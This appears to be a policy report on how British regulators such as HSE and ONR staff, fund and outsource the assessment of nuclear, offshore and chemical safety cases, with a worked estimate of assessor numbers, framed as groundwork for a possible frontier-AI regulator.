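# Staffing and Funding the Regulators That Assess Safety Cases, from UK Nuclear and Offshore Regulation to Frontier AI

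## What a safety case regulator does and who pays for it

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a specific operation is acceptably safe. In several hazardous industries, the company running the operation must write one, and a public regulator must examine it before the work starts or while it continues. British regulators call the company the duty holder because it has the legal duty to control the risk. The regulator's expert examination, called the assessment, can end in acceptance, a permission, a set of conclusions or a demand for more work. Britain has regulated nuclear sites, chemical plants and offshore oil and gas platforms this way for decades. No developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) yet needs a public body to accept its safety case before proceeding. A regulator created for that purpose would take on work that British regulators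 already staff and charge for.

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of a production platform to show in its safety case that its management system will keep the platform within the law and that it audits that system properly. The operator must also show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned suitable measures to control them.

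*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes a platform from the 1970s whose operator had modified it to receive a pipeline from a second field. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so any break there would have had major consequences. The modifications cost about £6 million. A good safety case for that platform would let a reader trace the risk from a possible break in this pipework to what would escape and whom it could kill, and then to the equipment that would stop it and how well that equipment has to perform.

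The operator writes the safety case, and the regulator assesses it. Wilkinson, then an offshore safety official in the Australian government, gives the standard reasons, which are that whoever creates a risk should manage it and that only the operator knows the installation well enough. He also thinks the process of writing a safety case does more good than the finished document. For example, one operator, anticipating the offshore regulations, built a separate support structure for its accommodation block and joined it to the main complex by a 70-metre bridge. It chose the length by predicting what would happen if a riser (a pipe bringing oil or gas up from the seabed) failed. Wilkinson's evidence is mostly examples like this and favourable opinions from people in the industry, though he also cites a 1995 Aberdeen University study that found a positive effect on offshore safety. Major accidents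 are too rare for accident counts to have settled whether safety cases improve safety.

### Three British regimes

The nuclear regime is the oldest. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required plants to have a licence before operating, and Wilkinson notes that a standard licence condition requires the holder to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Onshore chemical sites came under a similar duty in 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people and a disaster at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. The offshore industry followed only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988.

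The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, assesses offshore safety cases. It also examines onshore cases, called safety reports, under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH). HSE works with an environment agency on COMAH, as its *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (2025) explains. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety and security, and takes HSE's place under COMAH on licensed nuclear sites.

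| | Offshore | COMAH | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | HSE; for oil and gas, jointly with the Secretary of State | HSE (or ONR) with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales | ONR |
| Duty holder | Operator of a production installation; owner of any other installation | Operator of the site | Site licensee |
| Submission | Safety case | Safety report, from "upper tier" sites holding the largest quantities of dangerous substances | Safety case, under a licence condition |
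| Timing | Six months before production starts; three months before a non-production installation moves into position to operate | Before operation begins | Before operation, and again for major new steps |
| Decision | Acceptance | Conclusions, or a prohibition | Licence and later permissions |

An offshore operator may not operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, so the regulator can hold up work simply by not deciding. Acceptance also makes the company's description of how it works legally binding because, as Wilkinson points out, running the facility any other way is then an offence. The duty holder must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and submit any material change, normally three months ahead. HSE then decides only on the parts of the case that cover the change. The regulator can also order revisions, suspend a case if it does not accept the revisions,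 and prohibit operation where the proposed precautions are insufficient.

COMAH's written requirements are looser. The authority must, within a reasonable time, either send the operator its conclusions on the report or, if necessary, prohibit operation of all or part of the site. Operators do not need formal acceptance, although HSE tells companies that it must assess every new report before they begin to operate. Operators review their reports every five years. HSE promises the outcome on a revised report within four months, or six if the changes are more significant.

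A nuclear regulator can keep making decisions about a single site for decades. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records permissions to build facilities for dealing with plutonium at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. In the same year ONR cleared the transfer of Hunterston B, a closed power station, to a new operator under a new site licence.

*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's instructions to its offshore inspectors under an earlier version of the law, describes acceptance as a professional judgement that the document contains the required information and a reasoned case. Acceptance does not mean that the installation is safe. The company has to "demonstrate" its claims, which HSE interprets as showing rather than proving them. A demonstration fails if, for example, the hazard analysis is too poor to support the decisions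 based on it, or if further risk reduction is reasonably practicable, meaning worth its cost given the size of the risk. So the assessor does not redo the company's analysis, but has to know enough to see where it has gone wrong. That is less work than redoing the analysis, but it is no easier to recruit people who can do it.

The duty holder pays for most of this. According to HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024), the assessment fee covers everything from the case's arrival to its acceptance and the completion of HSE's records. HSE charges separately for inspection, including visits to check whether the platform matches the case. Under COMAH, each public body involved charges by the hour and sends its own invoice. ONR also recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, though it began reviewing its funding regime after a government review of nuclear regulation in 2025.

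### Why the work needs specialists

Checking a fixed rule takes less expertise. Wilkinson quotes a British regulation of 1965 on power presses: after setting the tools, nobody could use the press until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can find out whether that happened without being able to design a press. The engineers who wrote the rule did the hard thinking once, for every press in the country. (Wilkinson believes the rule worked only because active inspectors enforced it, so fixed rules are not free either.)

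With a safety case, somebody has to think through the risks again for each site. On one offshore gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block. The operator's quantitative risk assessment, a calculation of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, showed that the risk did not justify any changes, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise. Moving the pipe or building a new accommodation platform was not reasonably practicable, but the platform got stronger blast walls, stronger pipeline supports and an automatic system for releasing pressure. A checker who only confirmed that the safety case contained a risk calculation would have accepted it without these improvements.

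The numbers in a safety case can mislead in ways that only a specialist will notice. Wilkinson writes that there may be plenty of data on how often valves fail, but it is unclear how far the data apply to the very large, individually made shutdown valves on offshore platforms. Assessment therefore typically takes a group of people who know the technology, its management and the particular installation. HSE usually runs each case as a small project with a deadline, and it introduced peer review of the decisions.

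A regulator still needs staff after it accepts a safety case. Inspectors often find that an installation differs from its case, which can make a well-run site look bad or a poor one look good. Wilkinson thinks accidents usually happen because operators fall short of their own standards. If he is right, a regulator that spent its whole budget on reading documents would miss the most common cause of accidents.

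### What Braithwaite says about the cost of approval

The best-known theoretical account of this kind of regulation is *Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982). It starts from the claim that governments will never have enough inspectors, while companies left alone will ignore rules that cost them money. Braithwaite proposes making each company write its own rules to fit its circumstances. A government agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak, after giving citizens' groups a chance to comment, and could not approve anything below minimum standards set by the legislature. The company would then pay for an internal compliance group to enforce the rules. If management overruled that group, the group's director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence, just as departing from an accepted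 safety case is offshore.

One objection is that the agency must approve thousands of rulebooks instead of writing one. Braithwaite takes this seriously and cites figures from American coal mines, which already submitted their own plans for roof support, dust control and ventilation. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration told him that approval had been slow at first, but that most plans by then took a couple of person-days. An innovative plan could take up to thirty. About ninety per cent of the dust control plans were just agency questionnaires that the company had filled in.

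The gap between the two review times matters more than either number because an agency's workload depends on its mix of plans. Suppose it receives a hundred plans, of which ten are innovative and need thirty person-days each, while the other ninety need two. The total is 480 person-days. If all hundred were innovative, it would be 3,000. Offshore platforms and nuclear plants are probably much closer to the innovative end than a routine dust plan is, and a regulator whose companies all bring new technology should not budget for two days per plan.

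Braithwaite guesses that the agency would still save money overall. Junior civil servants could approve routine rules by following guidelines, whereas rules for a whole industry have to go through many senior officials and politicians. Even if approval cost more, he expects the agency to save more than that on enforcement, because the companies would do most of the inspecting.

I̶t is hard to carry either argument over to safety cases.

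A junior official with a guideline cannot judge whether valve data apply to a valve that nobody has built before. Braithwaite concedes that company lawyers would spend longer on the rules than any government employee, and that many companies would get provisions past an agency that had not understood their implications. He writes that standard air routes need only routine approval but an unusual one, such as Auckland to Antarctica, needs painstaking work, and he partly blames the lack of that work for the crash of a DC-10 on Mount Erebus. Britain can get only part of the enforcement saving, because HSE still inspects the sites whose safety cases it has assessed.

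*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) repeats the mining figures unchanged and adds no new measurement. Ayres and Braithwaite expect business regulators to remain chronically short of resources, and they see making industry pay as a way to narrow the gap. If taxes fund the regulation of chemicals, chemical companies will not pay most of the bill, whereas costs the companies bear directly go into the price of chemicals. Ayres and Braithwaite make this point about companies' internal compliance staff, but it applies equally to a regulator's fees. They also allow that government monitors can be more efficient than internal staff where firms are small, or where it is useful for someone to carry good ideas from one firm to another.

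### What a regulator's designer has to decide

The first step is to estimate the workload, and the number of companies is a poor guide to it. Two companies that change their operations every few months could require more assessment than twenty that submit a case and leave it unchanged until the five-year review. The estimate also needs to allow for novelty and for inspection after acceptance.

A regulator could employ a specialist in every discipline a safety case might involve, or buy some of the analysis from outside and keep enough expertise to judge it. Either way, it needs people whom the regulated companies also want to hire. Braithwaite found that company inspectors in the pharmaceutical industry tended to be better trained than the government's, and ONR still lists a sector-wide skills shortage among its challenges. Pay is part of the problem, as is the time it takes a good engineer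 or scientist to learn to judge someone else's argument.

All three British regimes charge the duty holder, but some of a regulator's work has no duty holder to bill. HSE and its COMAH partners, for instance, do not charge for advice to companies that are not yet subject to the regulations, and a new regulator would have to hire and train assessors before it had any cases to bill for.

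## Estimating assessment work and setting the number of assessors

A regulator can estimate how many assessors it needs by adding up a year's casework in hours and dividing by the hours one assessor has for casework in a year. For new safety cases, it multiplies the number of cases it expects that year by the number of technical topics in each (such as process safety or electrical control systems) and by the hours a specialist spends on a topic. It adds the hours for inspecting sites, investigating incidents, and reassessing cases after companies change their operations.

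Assessors needed = (submissions × topics × hours per topic + inspection + investigation + re-assessment) ÷ casework hours per assessor

The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are hard to find. HSE publishes some of them, mainly so that companies can estimate what they will have to pay, and a planner has to assume the rest.

### Hours per safety case

HSE gives the time it spent assessing five offshore safety cases, and its *Charging for COMAH Activities* (2010) gives similar figures for three onshore safety reports.

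| Installation or site | Regime | HSE hours |
|---|---|---|
| Floating production and storage vessel of novel design | Offshore | 1,110 |
| Oil refinery (report in ten volumes) | COMAH | 996 |
| Floating production unit with wells on the seabed | Offshore | 814 |
| Production platform joined by a bridge to an accommodation platform | Offshore | 629 |
| Petrochemical plant (seven volumes) | COMAH | 511 |
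| Deep-water drilling rig | Offshore | 281 |
| Agrochemical warehouses (one volume) | COMAH | 142 |
| Gas platform that normally has nobody on board | Offshore | 133 |

The onshore figures are old and leave out the environment agency's time, which added 46 to 90 hours per report. HSE warns companies that the examples may not be typical, because its effort depends on the quality of what they submit.

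Even so, the figures show that size explains only part of the difference in assessment time. The longest assessment took eight times as long as the shortest. The bridge-linked platforms had about 80 people on board and produced 48,000 barrels of oil a day. The floating vessel had room for 47 people and could process 30,000 barrels a day, yet HSE took nearly twice as long to assess it, probably because it was novel, like the innovative coal mine plans that Braithwaite described.

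None of these totals is broken down by topic, but a rough breakdown is possible for COMAH. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists nine sets of assessment criteria. Five cover mechanical engineering, electrical control and instrumentation, process safety, human factors and emergency response. Another covers the accident prevention policy and safety management system, and one is environmental. The remaining two cover the site description and the prediction of possible accidents there. If the environment agency handles the environmental set, HSE's specialists share the other eight, which average about 125 hours each for the refinery, 64 for the petrochemical plant and 18 for the warehouses. The topics are the same each time, so nearly all the variation is in how long each one takes.

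The offshore totals also understate the work, because HSE records some of it as inspection. This includes detailed advice to a company before submission, and questions still open after the decision if they did not delay it. A weak safety case can therefore take a lot of specialist time that never appears under "assessment", and a new regulator that based its staffing on HSE's assessment hours alone would have too few assessors.

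Re-assessing an already accepted safety case takes much less time. The 2015 offshore regulations gave the industry three years to bring every existing safety case under the new rules. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) reports that 320 installations made the change and that the regulator charged an average of about £8,100 to assess each one. At £322 an hour, HSE's offshore rate before April 2026, that would pay for about 25 hours. The rate was probably lower during the transition, but even £200 an hour gives only about 40 hours, less than a third of the time HSE spent on the simplest new installation in the table.

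Nuclear reactor designs take far more work to assess than anything in the table. ONR assesses them in steps. In 2025/26 it completed the second step for two small reactors, one from GE Vernova Hitachi and one from Holtec, and continued the third step for a Rolls-Royce design. Each design can occupy a range of specialists for years, so it makes more sense to set aside a team than to multiply the number of topics by the hours per topic.

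### Sampling

The regulator partly decides how many hours to spend on each topic, because assessors do not examine every part of a safety case in the same depth. They examine selected parts closely and use what they find to judge how far to trust the rest.

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the offshore assessment process. HSE first does a quick review, by day 15, and sends back any case with little prospect of acceptance. An assessment manager then tells each specialist in writing what to cover. Specialists must keep to that scope and need not reassess anything HSE has already accepted. If the company's demonstration falls short, a specialist records an "assessment issue", which the company must answer. The assessment manager combines the topic assessments into a recommendation, and a more senior official makes the decision. HSE allows 180 days for a new production installation and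 90 for a drilling rig or a material change.

According to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, onshore sampling extends to the site itself, where inspectors check a selection of the control measures that matter most for its major hazards. They visit more often where the hazards are greater or the operator has performed badly. HSE tries to keep desk-based assessment of revised reports short so that inspectors can spend more time checking whether the site matches its report. The first inspection after such an assessment comes six to nine months later, and any concerns the assessors had about the report determine which specialists go.

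Suppose a safety report analyses forty accident scenarios and an assessor picks eight of them at random to check. If one analysis is badly wrong, the assessor has a 20 per cent chance of picking it. If five are wrong, the chance of picking at least one is about 69 per cent. Checking sixteen scenarios would double the reading and raise those chances to 40 and 94 per cent.

So a modest sample is fairly good for detecting sloppy analysis across a company's work, but it is likely to miss an isolated mistake. Real assessors do better because they focus on the scenarios that could do the most harm. They can still miss a serious error in something that looked minor. HSE tells operators that they remain responsible for all their risk controls, including those that inspectors did not check. A regulator that wants to catch isolated errors has to pay for many more hours per topic.

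### A worked example

The following example estimates how many assessors are needed for a year of offshore regulation, using HSE's figures where they exist and guesses elsewhere.

The 320 installations that Burger counted can serve as an example. If the year's new safety cases are the five offshore ones in the table above, and each involves eight topics, as in the COMAH calculation, then the three large production installations average 106 hours per topic, the unattended platform 17 and the drilling rig 35.

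Suppose also that companies submit 100 material changes, each affecting two topics at 20 hours a topic. The 100 is a guess, while the 40 hours per change comes from the upper estimate for the transition. Companies must also send HSE a summary of every five-yearly review, as HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains. For 320 installations, that makes 64 summaries a year, each of which might take 15 hours to read.

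HSE says a typical inspection team has three inspectors, each charging for about ten days of 7.4 hours. An installation gets between zero and two inspections a year, so the example assumes 200 inspections in total.

Investigations are the least predictable item. Onshore, HSE spent 1,114 hours investigating a serious refinery fire that led to a prosecution, and four and a half hours on a gas leak that the company had already investigated. The example allows for two serious investigations and fifty small ones.

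| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Large new production installations | 3 × 8 topics × 106 hours | 2,544 |
| New unattended platform | 1 × 8 topics × 17 hours | 136 |
| New drilling rig | 1 × 8 topics × 35 hours | 280 |
| Material changes | 100 × 2 topics × 20 hours | 4,000 |
| Five-yearly review summaries | 64 × 15 hours | 960 |
| Inspections | 200 × 3 inspectors × 74 hours | 44,400 |
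| Serious investigations | 2 × 1,100 hours | 2,200 |
| Small investigations | 50 × 40 hours | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | **56,520** |

The number of assessors needed depends on how many of these hours one person can work in a year. A year has about 260 weekdays. HSE's *Offshore Process Engineering*, a job advertisement for a specialist inspector, offers 30 days' leave after five years' service, plus bank holidays and one extra day. With eight bank holidays, that leaves 221 working days, or 1,635 hours.

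Assessors cannot spend all of those hours on casework. The advertised job includes giving expert advice across HSE and the industry, contributing to technical standards and sitting on working groups, and they also lose time to illness and training. Travel takes up more time, since HSE counts an offshore visit only from check-in to landing back on shore. If 60 per cent of working time is left for casework, each assessor has 981 hours a year, and the regulator needs 58 assessors. At 50 per cent it needs 69, and at 70 per cent it needs 49.

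According to the same advertisement, applicants should expect six to eight offshore trips a year, for inspections and investigations together. This range provides a check on the estimate of 58 assessors. In the example, 200 inspections by teams of three require 600 individual trips, or more than ten per assessor. At seven trips each, the regulator would need 86 assessors.

This large gap probably arises because the 60 per cent is too high. If 86 people shared the 56,520 hours, each would spend only 40 per cent of their working time on casework. Alternatively, the example may leave out some casework that HSE's specialists do. Either way, a planner should budget for 86 people, not 58, because inspectors who are already making as many trips as they can manage will not make ten, even if the calculation shows they have spare hours.

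Inspection takes almost four-fifths of the hours. New cases and material changes take 6,960 hours, about 12 per cent of the total, which is the work of seven assessors at 981 hours each. A regulator that set its budget by counting the safety cases it expected to receive would leave out most of the work.

Seven people cannot cover eight topics, however. Each topic needs at least one specialist, and probably a second to check the first one's judgement and cover absences. With two per topic, the regulator would need sixteen people, although the assessment work would fill only seven people's time. HSE can keep such a team busy because the same specialists also inspect platforms and investigate accidents. A regulator with few cases to assess and little inspection to do would have to pay for idle time or use outside specialists for some topics.

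### How many people HSE and ONR have

According to HSE's advertisement, its Energy Division, which regulates the offshore industry, employs "around 140 professional engineers and scientists". That is one for every 2.3 of Burger's 320 installations. The real ratio of staff to installations is lower, because the same people also regulate pipelines, mines, diving and renewable energy. The worked example's figure of 86 is at least compatible with a division of this size, although HSE does not publish how it divides its staff between sectors.

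A regulator also needs staff who are not assessors. The offshore organisation that HSE was building after Piper Alpha had 226 staff in April 1992, of whom 108 were inspectors (Barrell, 1992). The others included scientific and technical staff, people working on policy and legislation, and administrators. At that ratio, a regulator with 86 assessors would have about 180 staff. That may be high, because an organisation still writing its regulations probably needs more policy staff than a settled one, but a budget that covered only the assessors would certainly be too low. Under HSE's offshore procedure, for example, each safety case has a coordinator, and several layers of managers check the assessors' work.

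The same caution applies to ONR's staff total, which averaged 658 full-time equivalents in 2025/26, down from 668 the year before. Both figures cover everyone it employs. Besides nuclear safety and security, ONR regulates the transport of radioactive material and ordinary workplace safety on licensed sites, and it accounts for nuclear material under international safeguards. Dividing 658 by the number of nuclear sites would therefore greatly overstate its assessment capacity. Even ONR has not settled how to plan its workforce. It lists among the year's achievements that it "developed an approach" to forecasting the staff and skills it will need.

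The number of HSE inspectors of all kinds fell from 1,651 in 2003 to 1,187 in 2010 and 974 in 2022, a drop of 41 per cent overall, according to *HSE under pressure* (2023), a report by Prospect, the trade union that represents them. Some of the fall may reflect reorganisation, since HSE handed over rail and nuclear regulation to other bodies during the period. Prospect also reports a milder decline in the two divisions that handle most safety cases, the Energy Division and the Chemicals, Explosives and Microbiological Hazards Division, but gives no figures for either.

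According to Prospect's members, many COMAH sites had no agreed inspection plan because HSE was short of regulatory and specialist inspectors. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than a fall in inspector numbers, since the number of hazardous sites may have fallen too. The scale of the problem is uncertain, because the claim rests on what members told Prospect, which campaigns for better pay and more staff. If the claim is right, the missing plans also make it harder for HSE to forecast its work and to know how much is not getting done, because each plan is supposed to estimate the time HSE will spend on the site that year, including the time for assessing any safety report.

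### Why estimates go wrong

HSE's cost forecast for the 2015 transition was too high. According to Burger, officials expected 386 installations at about £9,400 each, or £3.6 million. The actual cost was about £2.6 million. Neither the number of installations nor the cost of each was far off, but the two errors multiplied. Equally large errors in the other direction would have left the regulator with 40 per cent more work than planned.

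Poor submissions take the most work when they are just good enough to pass the first review. HSE can return a hopeless case within the first fifteen days, but once a case is past that review, HSE sends each assessment issue to the company and sends it back again if the specialist finds the answer inadequate. The assessment manager then has to consider whether HSE can still meet the decision date, which it can move only with the company's agreement. COMAH assessors can also ask for further information, and HSE charges for the time they spend on it. The fee covers the cost but doesn't increase the number of specialists available to do the work.

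Inspections generate follow-up in the same way. Under HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2023), which covers offshore inspections, the company has 28 days to respond to a letter listing what the inspectors found, and the inspectors have another 28 days to review its response. They cannot close an issue just because the company has a plan to fix it. Open issues come up for review every six months. If companies are slow to fix problems, the regulator will start each year with work left over from the last one.

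**Surges.** A regulator staffed for its average annual workload can have too few assessors when several cases arrive together. For a new production installation, HSE's offshore specialists have about ten weeks, from day 16 to day 85, to begin their written assessments and raise issues with the company. An assessor with 981 casework hours a year has about 190 in that time. Suppose the three large cases in the worked example arrive together, and each needs 106 hours from an electrical specialist, or 318 hours in total. If all of that work falls within the ten weeks, it needs two specialists and fills most of their time. Spread over the whole year, it would take about a third of one specialist's time.

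A regulator can handle peaks in work by setting a longer deadline. HSE gives itself up to twelve months to send its conclusions on a new COMAH report, so it can spread out the work from a busy period without hiring, but the company waits longer to start operating.

Governments also create surges in assessment work. The owners of drilling rigs and other non-production installations complained to Burger that they had only a year to submit their transitional cases. One company said the transition had disrupted material change submissions that fell due at the same time. HSE does not accept two safety cases for one installation at once. This spares its specialists from assessing a case that is still changing, but it can leave a company waiting for one assessment to finish before it can submit the next case. Surges caused by accidents are worse because nobody can schedule them. HSE says that investigations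 seriously affect its planned work, and in the worked example one more investigation the size of the refinery fire would take more time than one full assessor has for casework in a year.

Industry participants told Burger that some offshore safety cases had passed 1,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one specialist needs 33 hours to read a document that long. HSE charged about that many hours in total for the average transitional case, so its specialists cannot normally have been reading everything. But inspectors said that they had to read the whole document when a company had not marked its changes, and some companies rewrote their cases from scratch, which meant a complete re-assessment. If eight specialists each had to read all 1,000 pages, a change that should take 40 hours to assess would take more than 260.

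Companies partly blamed the regulator. They told Burger that safety cases now needed more detailed descriptions and contained more duplication, and that different inspectors wanted different amounts of detail. A company that cannot predict which specialist will assess its safety case has good reason to include everything. These complaints come from a small survey, which 27 companies, 17 safety representatives and 14 inspectors answered in full or in part. Most respondents still thought a safety case was the best way to control major hazards, but they worried that the people working on an installation would not read such a long document, and one safety representative called the safety case almost impenetrable for workers.

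*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce set up by the Prime Minister, recommends returning the safety case to its original purpose as a document for the duty holder to use, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The taskforce sees this as part of a wider problem in which the system punishes failure but cannot reward success, so people protect themselves with elaborate procedures. It adds that nuclear companies have little financial incentive to challenge excessive demands because many are near-monopolies.

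The diagnosis is plausible, and the offshore complaints lend it some support. It is harder to say how much nuclear paperwork is unnecessary. The taskforce's claims are difficult to check because it did not directly reference its consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. It was also looking for ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply, though it credits the sector with an excellent safety record and says it does not intend to weaken nuclear safety.

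ONR says it worked closely with the taskforce, has begun implementing its recommendations, and will keep removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining rigorous safety standards. It has also discussed with companies how to apply the legal test of reasonable practicability more proportionately. ONR has not given a figure for how much assessment time any of this will save.

Shortening a safety case may reduce assessment time by less than it reduces the page count. A specialist who cannot find the evidence for a claim in a short safety case will ask for it, and reading the reply also takes time. A company that writes the document mainly for its own engineers may leave out background that an outside assessor lacks. Requiring companies to mark every change since the last accepted version would be a safer way to save hours. HSE already tells its offshore specialists that they need not reassess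 what it has accepted before, but they can skip that material only if they can see which parts are new.

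## Choosing which expertise to employ and which to buy

A small regulator can buy some of its expertise when it needs it, instead of employing two specialists in each of eight topics and leaving many of them idle. It can pay an outside specialist, called a technical support contractor, to analyse part of a safety case, but the regulator still makes the decision. This works only if the regulator is an "intelligent customer", meaning that somebody there can tell good analysis from bad.

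### Two kinds of intelligent customer

Inspectors use ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) to judge whether a nuclear site licensee has kept enough expertise of its own. ONR defines an intelligent customer as an organisation that knows when it needs outside work, can specify that work and set standards for it, supervises it, and can evaluate the result before accepting it. If contractors prepare a licensee's safety case, for example, the licensee must check that they used a suitable method and the right data. It must also be able to challenge their analysis and lead the presentation of the argument to ONR, but its staff do not need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves.

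The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries adopt, asks much the same of regulators. Under the IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), a regulator should know enough to identify a problem, decide whether outside help is needed, supervise that help and evaluate the advice. The guide replaced *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013), which set adequate competence in every core regulatory function as the minimum.

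The two uses are easy to confuse because both can apply to the same technical question. Suppose a licensee hires a consultancy to calculate how hot a reactor's fuel would get after a pipe break, and ONR hires another to repeat the calculation. Each must understand the work it bought. ONR could find that the licensee is an excellent intelligent customer and still be unable to follow its own contractor's report. So ONR's guide for licensees is not evidence of how well ONR manages its own contractors.

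ONR also lets licensees count some "embedded contractors" towards their core expertise, if they train and work under the licensee's own arrangements. The IAEA wants regulators to have enough in-house technical expertise, and links this to independence. A regulator that cannot judge an argument for itself has to trust either the company that wrote it or the consultant who reviewed it.

### What to buy and what to keep

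A freedom of information release, ONR's *FOI202512054*, lists forty contracts, worth about £7.0 million in total, that ONR placed from November 2022 under its technical services framework. A framework is an agreement with suppliers chosen in advance, from whom the buyer can then order individual jobs. More than half of the money went on assessing new reactor designs. These five contracts show the range of work:

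| Work | Contractor | Value | Likely reason for buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety analysis of the Rolls-Royce small reactor, over two years | GRS | £1,565,000 | Separate calculation with specialist software |
| Civil engineering support for the third step of the same assessment | Arup | £706,000 | Temporary peak in work |
| Cyber security specialist embedded in the GE Vernova Hitachi assessment for a year | TÜV SÜD | £137,000 | Temporary peak in work |
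| Research defining the threat from aircraft impact | Mott MacDonald | £104,000 | Rare specialism |
| Certified engineer to help inspectors observe earthquake checks at power stations | Mott MacDonald | £28,000 | Rare specialism, needed briefly |

ONR published only the titles, so the reasons are inferences, but they fit the general reasons for buying help given in ONR's *New Technical Services Framework* (2022): extra capacity, niche skills and access to specialist software or modelling.

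Independent calculations are probably the easiest work to contract out, because the regulator can define the question precisely and compare the answer with the company's. If GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, gets the same result as Rolls-Royce, ONR's assessor has more reason to trust the safety case. Otherwise, the assessor can ask the company about the specific difference.

For rare skills and busy periods, the choice depends partly on cost. In 2025/26 ONR spent £76.5 million on staff, or about £116,000 per full-time equivalent. At an assumed contractor rate of £1,200 a day, £116,000 would buy about 97 days of outside help, so a topic that needs fewer days than that a year would be cheaper to contract out. But the regulator still needs one employee who understands each topic, so it can save only on the second specialist. A regulator with eight topics might employ eight specialists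 instead of sixteen and buy the rest of the work, but each specialist would then have no colleague in the same discipline to check their judgement.

The overall judgement on a safety case should stay with the regulator. A contractor hired only to analyse the pipework cannot weigh the findings against the control systems and the quality of the company's management. Enforcement is also poorly suited to contractors, because it uses legal powers that Parliament gave to appointed inspectors, and because a consultant who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to be lenient.

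The IAEA is more permissive than this. Its 2013 guide lists inspection and enforcement among the areas where a regulator may need outside support, and allows contractors to carry out inspection services if national rules permit. A lawyer advising on a prosecution is an uncontroversial example of outside support for enforcement. In every case, the regulator remains responsible for its decisions.

### How to buy advice

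**Deciding what to ask.** The regulator first works out what it needs to know and why its own staff cannot find out. The IAEA lists several good reasons to use outside experts, including a shortage of staff, a project that needs unusual skills and the wish for a second opinion. If the regulator asks a contractor whether a cooling system is safe, it is asking the contractor to make the regulator's decision. It can avoid this by asking a narrower question, such as how hot the fuel would get after a particular pipe break, calculated with different software from the designer's.

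The specification for contracted work sets out the objective, scope, timetable, level of expertise and expected product. ONR's *Call Off Contract*, a template from its 2018 framework, offers a choice between a fixed price and capped day rates. Under day rates, the contractor must tell ONR when it has spent 80 per cent of the cap. Either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice, so ONR could lose a contractor in the middle of an assessment.

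The IAEA thinks regulators choose contractors best by comparing several bids. When ONR chose suppliers for its latest framework, which began on 1 November 2026, it gave quality 80 per cent of the marks and price 20 per cent (Cabinet Office, 2026). The quality marks cover technical ability, an interview and "social value". Jobs worth more than £150,000 go to a further competition among the suppliers.

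**Checking for conflicts of interest** An expert has a conflict if, for example, they have a financial tie to the industry or are advising a reactor designer on the same issue, even in another country. ETSON (2013), a guide from a network of European technical safety organisations, adds that nobody should assess work they took part in.

ONR relies heavily on contractors to declare their own conflicts of interest. ONR (2020) told a forum of non-governmental organisations that suppliers sign a conflicts protocol when they join the framework and must declare any conflict each time they bid. Firms with a conflict they cannot resolve usually withdraw. If the conflict is only potential, the firm proposes a remedy and an ONR panel decides whether the work can go ahead. ONR has made firms separate their staff, offices or computer systems, and it can audit these measures and end the contract if a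 firm breaks its terms.

By June 2020 ONR had never rejected a contractor because of a conflict of interest. It credited its self-declaration system, and some suppliers had told it that they were not bidding because they had a conflict. But ONR would have the same record if firms had hidden their conflicts and nobody had noticed. It also cannot count how many firms chose not to bid because of a conflict, since firms do not have to give a reason.

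**Supervising the work.** A consultant often needs information that belongs to the duty holder. The regulator can require the duty holder to supply commercial secrets, but it should tell their owner before sharing them with the consultant and arrange to keep them confidential. The IAEA also wants the regulator to approve and supervise any contact between the consultant and the duty holder, in case the duty holder mistakes a consultant's remark for a regulatory demand. The person supervising the consultant must not steer them towards a preferred answer.

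The contractor's report should explain its methods and results in enough detail for the regulator to judge them. An assessor compares the report with the specification, decides whether to use the advice, and records how the regulator dealt with any differences of professional opinion. The regulator then makes its own decision and is accountable for it, even if it relied on the contractor's advice.

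### What ONR spends on technical support

ONR reports its spending on technical support contractors separately from its other costs.

| Year | Technical support (£ million) | Operating expenditure (£ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 2.9 | 84.4 | 3.4% |
| 2022/23 | 1.0 | 88.4 | 1.1% |
| 2023/24 | 1.2 | 98.9 | 1.2% |
| 2024/25 | 2.3 | 101.1 | 2.3% |
| 2025/26 | 3.6 | 103.4 | 3.5% |

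ONR budgeted £8.0 million for 2025/26 and underspent by £4.4 million. Most of the expected work was for reactor design assessments. ONR attributes the underspend to the timing of the programmes, the advice they turned out to need, and the use of its own staff instead of contractors. It says the effect on the assessments was minimal.

These figures make it unlikely that contractors do most of ONR's technical work. ONR spent 21 times as much on staff as on technical support, and the outside share is still only 6 per cent when the £2.6 million it spent on external research and support is included. ONR's own staff also took over some of the planned work, so it must have had people who could do it. ONR has not disclosed how much of the underspend this explains. If most of the underspend came from programme delays, ONR may still have to spend the money later.

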